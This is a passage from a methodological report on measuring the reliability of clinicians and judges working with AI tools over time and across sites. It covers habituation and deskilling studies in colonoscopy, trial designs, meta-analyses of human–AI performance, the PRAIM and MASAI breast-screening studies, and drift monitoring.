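Even when the global effect is the same, different immediate and habituation effects can require different remedies. If the AI hurts at first but helps later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting people practise before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first but the benefit shrinks, they suggest regular retraining, or showing advice only on cases where it is likely to help. But retraining may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately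 than those given advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

A negative habituation effect also doesn't show whether people have begun to follow the AI too much or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people to find out. The measures of reliance described earlier could also help if the record includes people's first answers.

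The benefit of an AI can shrink over a year without any habituation. Suppose the global effect was +6 points in month one and is +2 in month twelve. Perhaps the doctors have got used to the AI. Or perhaps unassisted doctors have become more experienced, or the patients have changed, so that the AI would now add only 2 points even for someone who had never seen it. In symbols,

change in global effect = change in immediate effect + habituation effect

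To separate the two, an assessor needs people who use the AI for the first time in month twelve.

### The bias from randomising case by case

The random withholding described earlier has a weakness when people change with use. Chance decides case by case whether a user sees the AI's output, so every user has the AI on some cases and not on others. The global effect compares always using the AI with never using it, and no user in the trial does either.

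Suppose that the doctors in the example get the AI on a random half of their cases, and that half the exposure causes half of each change. After a year, their assisted accuracy is 84% (86 − 2) and their unassisted accuracy is 78.5% (80 − 1.5). The trial would therefore show a benefit of 5.5 points, although the global effect is only 2 points. Recruiting more doctors would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. A test in the Dane County bail trial found no sign that the judge's earlier cases affected later ones, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the researchers acknowledged the test might have been too weak.

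The size and direction of the bias depend on how people change. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing deference, each user has an exposure level S, which starts at 0 and moves after every case:

new S = ρ × old S + (1 − ρ) × (1 if the AI was shown, otherwise 0)

Exposure, S, builds up more slowly the closer ρ is to 1. On assisted cases, the chance that the user agrees with the AI rises by b × S. S ends up close to 1 for someone who sees the AI on every case, but averages p for someone who sees it on a share p of cases. The trial therefore misses (1 − p) × b of the extra agreement. In the model, each extra point of agreement adds 2μ − 1 points of accuracy, where μ is the AI's accuracy.

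Wang and Baiocchi derive similar formulas for alert fatigue and for learning when the AI errs. The table gives the bias in a long trial, with an example in which the AI is right 80% of the time, users see it on half their cases and b is 0.2 in size:

| How users change | Bias in the estimated benefit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They follow the AI more as they use it | −(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × b | 6 points too low |
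| They follow it less each time it errs | +(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × (1 − μ) × b | 1.2 points too high |
| They learn to tell when it is right | −(1 − p) × b | 10 points too low |

Growing deference makes the AI look less useful than it is in this model because people are equally likely to follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. They can therefore never do better than the AI, and following it more always helps if it beats guessing. But a doctor who can spot some of the AI's mistakes may lose accuracy by deferring more. A trial that exposes her to the AI on only half her cases could then make it look more useful than it is. In all three models, people's unaided skill also stays the same.

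### Staggering the start and the end of access

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can measure all four effects, which they call a stepped double wedge. It assigns each user at random to a schedule of access. These are four of the ten schedules in a trial with five periods:

| Schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – | – |
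| Starts in period 4 | – | – | – | AI | AI |
| Stops in period 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | – |

In period 4, the average performance of "always" users minus that of "never" users gives the global effect. Similarly, new starters minus "never" users gives the immediate effect, "always" users minus new starters gives the habituation effect, and people who have just stopped minus "never" users gives the skilling effect. Other users start or stop in periods 2, 3 and 5, so the assessor can make the same comparisons then. Someone who is due to stop in period 5 still counts as an "always" user in period 4.

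The drawback is that each comparison uses only some of the people. In simulations of growing deference, Wang and Baiocchi compared the typical error of the two designs, counting both bias and chance. Their design needed more than about 175 users to estimate the global effect better than case-by-case randomising when b was 0.2, about 830 when it was 0.1 and about 3,700 when it was 0.05. The median trial in their review had 89 users. If an organisation has so few users and only wants to know the global effect, it would do better to give some of them the AI throughout and the others no access. That simpler design also avoids this bias, but it cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation or measure lost skill.

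The proposed design assumes that users do not affect one another. Doctors who share an office may discuss the AI's mistakes, so a hospital group might have to randomise whole sites instead of individuals. The design also assumes that the AI does not change during the trial. After an update, long-term users would still have habits formed with the old version.

### How rarely trials look for these effects

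Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. All exposed at least one person to the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lasted after it was removed. About three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and the median user made 28 decisions.

The count of 51 is approximate. An AI tool searched and screened the papers and classified the trials, and one researcher checked its classifications. She corrected 36 of the entries on repeated exposure, some in each direction. Still, there would have to be a great many more mistakes for the true count to be a majority.

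### Colonoscopy in Poland

Some of the most direct evidence about lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

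Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced doctors performed without AI after its use had become routine. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the link with AI use remained after statistical adjustment.

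This before-and-after comparison was not randomised and had no group of doctors working without the software over the same months. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in patient mix as possible explanations for the fall.

The average detection rate could also have fallen because doctors with low rates did more of the later examinations, even if nobody had become less skilled. The interval for the 6-point fall is exactly what results from treating all 1,443 examinations as independent, so it does not account for some doctors changing more than others.

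Even if the loss of skill is real, patients examined with the AI may still be better off than before. The loss would matter most when doctors examine patients without the AI.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same loss in a prospective study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers expected the software to raise detection and the improvement to last after its removal. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

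| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill.

The inexperienced group's detection rate was 4.4 points higher after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, almost entirely because the examinations were divided differently among the doctors. Three of the seven doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and all three had below-average detection rates in the first phase. If every doctor had kept their first-phase rate, the change in how many examinations each performed would still have raised the group's average from 31.9%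 to 35.8%. The same problem could affect the Polish result, though there it would have to lower the average.

Like the Polish study, the trial had no group that went without the AI throughout. The inexperienced doctors had been participating for an average of 7 months at the time of their first-phase examinations and 24 months at the time of their last-phase ones. Doctors early in their careers may improve a lot in that time, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The inexperienced group also saw fewer cases of inflammatory bowel disease in the last phase. Doctors judged polyp size by eye, which is a less well-validated measure than laboratory-confirmed adenomas.

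The trial is also too small to rule out a loss of the size reported in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, where 1 means no change and a lower number means fewer polyps found. The 95% interval was 0.76 to 1.12, which corresponds to a final detection rate between about 23% and 31%. The Polish study's adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. These intervals overlap, so the two studies do not clearly contradict each other, although the trial counted polyps and the Polish study counted adenomas.

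Both results could also be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, while the Norwegians had lost access to it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear after the AI is gone. That is plausible, but their trial cannot show whether this happened, because nobody in it worked without AI during the middle phase. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied much on the software, since their detection rate did not rise when they had it.

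### Learning from the AI

Training with AI might improve people's unaided skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six Polish doctors performed without AI after training. Three had learned with AI and three without it. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seem to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, though many of the times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these doctors learned to look more carefully because of the frequent alerts during training.

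The study includes 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and any three doctors may happen to be better than another three. Orzeszko and colleagues give an interval of 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points for the difference. A correlation of just 0.01 between examinations by the same doctor would widen that interval to roughly −3 to 13 percentage points, according to the formula for effective sample size given earlier.

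*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) provides stronger evidence that people can learn from an AI, though it concerns a different skill, calibration. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that pictured white blood cells were cancerous. A person is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cells they rate at 80% are cancerous. The participants were right about 70% of the time, but nearly half of their estimates were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher, so they were far too confident.

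Participants first judged 100 cells with feedback, then practised with an AI whose prediction appeared after each answer, and finally judged another 120 cells without AI or feedback. Everyone practised with the same AI, which was 94% accurate, but saw its predictions in one of three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy because it had been trained on human judgements. Another saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, which were therefore usually close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only its answers.

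Only the first group became better calibrated. Its calibration error (a squared measure where 0 is perfect) fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The first group seems mainly to have learned to be less certain in general, and there was little evidence that it became better than the others at telling the two kinds of cell apart.

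The corrected probabilities described the AI more accurately, but they were poor examples for people who made far more mistakes than it did. A hospital that adjusts the AI's displayed confidence to help with today's decisions may therefore leave its staff's own confidence no more accurate, or possibly less. That could affect later decisions, since people use their confidence to decide when to overrule the AI. The experiment does not show whether the improvement would last for months.

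### Judges who drifted back

Court records show that judges' decisions can shift over years of using a risk tool. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson argued that there was virtually no evidence on how risk scores affect incarceration, crime or racial disparities once courts use them. The Intercept (2020) reports her findings from Kentucky. In the months after the state first made risk assessments mandatory, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the publication that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

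If nothing else had changed, the tool's immediate effect on releases would be +13 points and the habituation effect would be at least −6.5. But many things can change in a state's courts over several years, so to isolate habituation, Stevenson would have needed comparable judges who first received the tool in 2016.

In Virginia, the influence of a risk tool's recommendations on sentencing also declined over time, according to research by Stevenson and Doleac that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite in *Man and Machine*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest over-reliance, and that this should ease fears of automation bias. This offers some reassurance about the average judge, but a few judges could still defer too much while most ignore the tool.

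The decline also does not show whether decisions got better or worse. A judge may ignore a tool because she has learned where it fails or because she prefers her old habits. In another study, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. In Kentucky, the release rate alone is not enough to tell whether decisions improved, because nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released.

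### What one session can say about month twelve

A one-session experiment mainly measures the AI's immediate effect. It can show that an AI helps people who are new to it, or that people will follow its wrong advice, as the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. It may also capture some habituation, depending on how fast people change. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing deference, a user who makes 28 decisions, the median in their review, will have shown 94% of the eventual change by the end if ρ is 0.9, but only 24% if ρ is 0.99. In the second case, most of the change would happen after the experiment ended.

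An assessor cannot extend the trend from a short experiment, because people may change in different ways at different speeds. Doctors might learn within a week which alerts to ignore, then lose the skill to work without them over the following year. An improvement of 6 points in one session could shrink to 2 points by month twelve, grow larger, or turn into harm.

Safeguards against over-reliance may also become less effective over time. De Jong notes that prompts that make people think before accepting the AI's answer have reduced over-reliance in single sessions, but that people who see them every day may learn to click through them. A safeguard that works in an experiment could therefore have little effect a year later, when people may be deferring to the AI more.

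To find out what the AI contributes after a year of use, a hospital has to measure it at that point. If the hospital is introducing the AI gradually anyway, it can choose at random which doctors get access last. It can then compare those doctors, just before and just after they get access, with colleagues who have had it all year. New recruits would be easier to find but a poor substitute for the doctors who get access last, because they may also be less experienced.

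## Does reliability measured in one setting carry over to other users and places?

A hospital considering a process has no labelled record of its own, so it has to rely on records from elsewhere. Even if those records give a very precise average joint error, the hospital's own error could be quite different.

### The average and the spread between sites

Suppose a process has an average joint error rate of 10% across sites, and an assessor knows this figure exactly. The error rates at individual sites have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If these rates follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, so the error rate at a new site would probably be between about 4% and 16%. More data about the average would not narrow that range, because the average is already known exactly.

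In practice, an assessor has to estimate both the average and the spread. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, propose a prediction range for a new setting that accounts for both:

estimated average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation between sites and SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t depends on the number of sites and approaches 1.96 as that number grows. Adding sites shrinks SE and t, but τ stays as large as the real differences between sites. In this example, the average is 10%, τ is 3 points, and every site has so many cases that its own error rate is practically certain:

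| Sites in the record | 95% interval for the average | 95% range for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% to 14.8% | 0% to 24.4% |
| 12 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 3.0% to 17.0% |
| 100 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 4.0% to 16.0% |

With four sites, the range is too wide to be of much use, even if each site contributed 100,000 cases.

Recording more cases at each site makes it easier to estimate how much the sites really differ. With only 100 cases per site, chance alone would give the observed error rates a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the real differences also have a standard deviation of 3 points, the observed standard deviation would be √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, and an assessor who took the observed rates at face value would overestimate the variation between sites. Longer records correct this overestimate but don't reduce the real differences. The same is true of users, which is why extra cases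 from the same 20 people added so little to the effective sample size earlier.

The range also depends on error rates following a bell curve, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains. They may not, for example if most sites do fairly well and a few do very badly. Higgins and his co-authors point out that, for a distribution of any shape, at least 95% of sites lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the average. In the example, that only limits a new site's error rate to between 0% and 23.4%.

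The new site must also resemble the others, meaning that nobody has a reason to expect it to do better or worse than they do. A hospital with much older scanners or a different AI system doesn't meet this condition.

### Combining other sites' results with a few local cases

Once the new hospital has some outcomes of its own, it can combine them with the average from elsewhere. Higgins and colleagues describe a standard way to do this:

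estimate for the site = (1 − λ) × its own error rate + λ × the average

λ = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the site's own rate. If the hospital finds 16 errors in its first 100 cases, σ is about 3 points (using the average rate of 10%). That equals τ, so λ is 0.5 and the best estimate is 13%. If the rate is still 16% after 900 cases, σ is about 1 point, λ falls to 0.1 and the estimate rises to 15.4%. The hospital should therefore raise its estimate after a bad start, but not all the way to the observed rate, and rely less on other sites as its own record grows.

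### Some users gain and others lose

An AI that makes no difference on average can still help some users and harm others. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. An estimate's error was its distance from a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, one radiologist's error rose by 1.3 points and another's fell by 1.4. On the simpler question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect of AI ranged from an 8.9-point increase in error to a 5.6-point decrease.

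Some of this variation is chance. If researchers sort people by how much they seemed to benefit, the top half will look better than the bottom half even if everyone benefits equally. Yu and colleagues therefore adjusted each person's result towards the average. After this adjustment, the half who benefited more still improved by 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36. These changes nearly cancel out, so the average benefit was close to zero.

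A hospital would like to know in advance which radiologists will benefit from AI, but Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without AI did not predict this. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used different cases. The apparent link was largely due to chance, because someone who happens to do badly on one set of cases will look unskilled and will probably do better next time, with or without AI. The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect of experience, since the estimates for the groups it compared were each uncertain by about 0.3 points either way.

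Experience may matter more in colonoscopy. Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, compared examinations done with AI at one Austrian hospital in 2020 to earlier ones done without it. Trainees found adenomas in 42.9% of examinations with AI and 21.5% without, while experts found them in 39.8% and 33.3%. The trainees' gain was about 15 percentage points larger than the experts', but trainees did only about 50 of the examinations with AI, and the 95% interval for that difference, estimated from the published intervals, is roughly −6 to 35 points. The patients also differed. Planned polyp removals, in which a doctor is likely to find an adenoma, made up 15% of the examinations with AI but only 7% of the earlier ones.

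Even if trainees gain more from AI, they may still be less reliable than experts. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. A hospital staffed mostly by junior doctors should therefore not expect an error rate as low as the one specialists achieved with AI.

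### How an overall gain can hide a loss

Ferrario and colleagues warn that a gain across a whole dataset can hide a failure in a subgroup. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients:

| | Patients | Human alone | AI alone | Joint | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 900 | 12% | 10% | 7% | +3 |
| 70 and over | 100 | 12% | 20% | 16% | −4 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 12% | 11% | 7.9% | +3.1 |

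The overall result looks excellent, but older patients would be better off if the doctor worked without the AI. A geriatric clinic that adopted the process because of the overall result would make worse decisions.

The assessor could easily miss this loss even with separate results for older patients. Suppose using the AI corrected 6 of the doctor's mistakes among the 100 older patients and caused 10 new ones. The 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 12. The assessor would need records of almost 400 older patients, and so nearly 4,000 patients in all, before a loss of this size became statistically significant.

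A human–AI pair can even show complementarity overall but in none of the groups. In a clinic where half the patients are young and half are old, the doctor might err on 10% of the young and 4% of the old, the AI on 4% of the young and 10% of the old, and the two together on 5% of each. Overall, the doctor and the AI each err on 7% of patients when working alone, so the pair's 5% is a gain of 2 points. But within each group, the pair's error rate is 1 point higher than that of the doctor or the AI, whichever is better for that group. The clinic could reduce its error rate to 4% by leaving young patients to the AI and old ones to the doctor.

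### How results vary between tasks

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give the broadest view of how joint performance varies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, yielding 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers put these on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation among participants.

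Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). That interval applies only to the average. They also report that 97.7% of the variation between results (I²) was due to something other than sampling error. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* points out that I² is a proportion and does not show how far apart the results are.

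The published standard error of the average, about 0.08, gives a rough estimate of how much the experiments' results varied. If the 106 experiments counted about equally, their standard deviation was about 0.08 × √106, or 0.8. A new experiment of the same general kind could then have a g from about −1.9 to +1.4. If the results follow a bell curve, around four in ten new experiments would show complementarity, even though the average is clearly negative.

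The type of task accounts for some of this variation. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the human–AI pair did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pair did better on average (g = 0.19), though the interval of −0.09 to 0.48 includes zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks. A good result in report writing is therefore not evidence that a pair will do well at diagnosis.

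Performance also depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone. On average, the pair beat both when the human was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments by Cabrera and others in which the task changed but the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) did not. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, still below the AI's 73%. On pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

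A later synthesis covers generative AI, which the first rarely included. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The averages were similar to the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second average rests on only the 171 results that included the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

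In the 2024 synthesis, whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference, but in the 2026 synthesis, people gained more over working alone when it did. One possible reason is that explanations help only under certain conditions. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis and noted which experiments told participants the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations without this feedback, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though its interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero.

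Only 24 results came from experiments with both feedback and explanations, and no experiment varied only the feedback. Still, if Berger and colleagues are right, a hospital should check whether its staff would get similar feedback before it relies on an experiment. Radiologists, for example, rarely get feedback as quickly as the participants did.

### Two large studies of breast screening

PRAIM, the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites, some with AI support and some without. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 per 1,000 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

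The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to read all the examinations tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as the AI viewer's lack of a zoom function at first. As a result, 59% of the examinations in the AI group were tagged normal, compared with 53% in the other group. The researchers learned of this while they were still collecting data and had to change their planned analysis. The new analysis adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the images. It gave most weight to the kinds of examination that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without the AI.

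The adjustment changed the results considerably. The unadjusted rates per 1,000 were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without for cancer detection, and 44.5 and 38.4 for recall. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect on cancer detection. They found a difference of only 0.8% and took this as a sign that no bias remained. But the interval was −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias large enough to explain much of the 17.6% increase.

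MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided selection bias by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find but that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

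The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI-supported procedure "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. The interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. Lund University's news release about the trial, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, therefore overstates the result with the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline.

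Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In this trial, sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found:

sensitivity = cancers found by screening / (cancers found by screening + interval cancers)

The release gives 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combined with the two sensitivities, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the reported 29% increase. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the roughly 76 extra detections, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm, but detecting a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a dangerous one.

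The same concern applies to PRAIM. Of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread, and may never spread, into the surrounding tissue. PRAIM also followed women for as little as 200 days, so it cannot yet show whether AI support reduced interval cancers.

### Different protocols

| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who received AI support | Radiologists chose for each examination | Women assigned at random |
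| Radiologists per examination | At least two | One or two, depending on the AI's risk score |
| Help with reading | "Normal" tag before reading, alert after an unsuspicious reading | Marks on suspicious areas |
| Comparison | Two radiologists without AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| Women invited | Aged 50 to 69 | Aged 40 to 74 |
| Main evidence | Cancers found | Interval cancers over two years |

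MASAI assigned women to AI support at random, so it gives good evidence that the procedure as a whole caused the extra detections. The procedure also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of having only one radiologist read low-risk images. A clinic that adopted the marks but kept two readers for everyone would be using a process MASAI did not test.

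PRAIM is weaker evidence of cause and effect, but it shows how the AI performed in routine use across twelve sites and many radiologists. Detection rose by 12% to 23% in every subgroup of women by age, breast density and screening round, although three of the six confidence intervals included no change. Eisemann and colleagues conclude that the AI is suitable for the whole screening population. However, these subgroups compare women, and judging whether the benefit would carry over to a new site also requires knowing how much it varied between the twelve sites and between their radiologists.

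In PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer in 152,970 examinations, and both did in 107,769. The overall result is an average over these two arrangements, so a site that required both radiologists to use the AI might do better or worse.

Neither study tested complementarity, because neither measured how well the AI would have done alone. In PRAIM, the software rated every woman's images, but when only the software found something suspicious, the woman usually had no further tests. The studies can show that, on certain measures, radiologists with AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it. That comparison is more useful for a screening programme that already uses two radiologists.

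### Another protocol, another vendor, later years

The 20% or 30% increase in cancer detection in the two studies may not carry over to every programme that introduces AI support. Eisemann and colleagues mention another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Detection rose by 4% and recalls fell by 4%. The three studies differ in their patients and radiologists as well as their protocols, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in results is due to the protocol.

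PRAIM also includes a calculation for an unused protocol in which radiologists skip every examination tagged normal. Their workload would have fallen by 57%, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation accounts for the few cancers that radiologists found among the skipped examinations, but it assumes that they would have read the remaining examinations as they did in the study. Cancer would be more than twice as common among those examinations as among all examinations, and radiologists who knew this might recall more women.

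A different vendor's system would miss different cancers and raise different false alarms. Even the same software may need adjustment in a new country. The PRAIM developers set their cutoffs using earlier German mammograms, and Google's system in London shows that using a cutoff chosen on old images can lead to far too many recalls on new ones.

Results from 2021 to 2023 may also not apply to current software or users. During PRAIM, the vendor updated the product ten times and its AI models three times, so the published rates are averages over several versions. Eisemann and colleagues add that radiologists were still learning to use the AI and might behave differently with more experience. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022, but its results on interval cancers did not appear until January 2026.

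Two studies are also too few to estimate how much results vary between programmes. The formula for the prediction range needs at least three settings. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says in the Lund release that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening, and that starting mostly means connecting the software to existing IT systems. That may be true of installation, but a region could also first run the software on its own recent mammograms to see how many women it would send to a single radiologist and how many known cancers would be among them. This would not show how the region's radiologists will respond to the AI. For that, the region needs outcomes from its first months of use.

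## How can a loss of reliability be detected while the process is in use?

A hospital that has measured its joint error in the first months of use has to keep measuring it, because the cases, the AI and the users can all change. To do this, the hospital repeatedly tests whether recent cases differ from a baseline by more than chance would explain. It has to decide how much evidence to require before acting, since reacting too easily disrupts a process that works, while waiting for overwhelming evidence means more patients get wrong decisions.

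### Changed inputs and worse decisions

Dolin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. An input test checks whether the cases differ from those in the baseline. A performance test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than the hospital is willing to accept.

An input test needs no outcomes, so the hospital can run it on the day the cases arrive. But it can flag harmless changes, especially in large datasets. With 50,000 patients in each period, a rise in the share of patients over 70 from 30% to 31% is highly statistically significant, but it doesn't reduce overall accuracy if the process is equally accurate for older and younger patients.

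Some input checks would flag cases even if nothing had changed. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring service on past chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. At one trust, it flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual. Most had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient, so the check is useful for finding poor images. However, the researchers set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images' scores. A threshold set this way would flag nearly a tenth of almost any set of images, so the 78 flags are not evidence of a change.

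An input test can also miss a serious decline. When the hospital in the earlier example introduced a better heart failure drug, its patients looked the same as before but the error rate doubled. Dolin and colleagues propose testing performance after another test finds a change in the inputs or outcomes. This is reasonable for an AI working alone, because a fixed model can't get worse unless its cases or their outcomes change. In a joint process, users can get worse even when the cases and outcomes stay the same, so the hospital should test joint performance regularly, whatever the other tests find.

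### How many labelled cases a performance test needs

Suppose the joint error used to be p₀ and has risen to p₁. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital that runs one test needs about this many labelled cases:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk (one-sided, since only a rise matters) and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With a baseline of 10% and 50 labelled cases a week, the results are:

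| Joint error rises to | Labelled cases needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5,700 | 115 |
| 12% | 1,470 | 30 |
| 13% | 670 | 14 |
| 15% | 250 | 5 |

The hospital also has to wait for the outcomes. If they take six months to appear and the hospital labels only 50 of the 1,000 decisions staff make each week, it will notice a rise in the error rate to 13% about 40 weeks after it happened. By then, the process will have made about 1,200 extra errors.

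These figures assume that the hospital knows the baseline error rate exactly. If it estimated the 10% from 2,000 past cases, detecting a rise to 13% takes about 1,050 new cases instead of 670. A hospital that tolerates a rise of up to 1 percentage point before acting has to show that the error rate is above 11%, which takes about 1,590 cases if the true rate is 13%.

The formula also treats the cases as independent. Lasting differences between doctors largely cancel out if the same 20 doctors made the baseline decisions. If the staff have changed, 670 cases may be far too few, because with the correlation used earlier, decisions by 20 doctors are equivalent to at most 400 independent cases, however many they make.

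### Why weekly tests cause false alarms

A hospital will not want to wait 14 weeks before looking at its data. But if it runs an ordinary test every week, each test carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and each test uses only the latest week's cases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, after 14 weeks, and 93% after a year.

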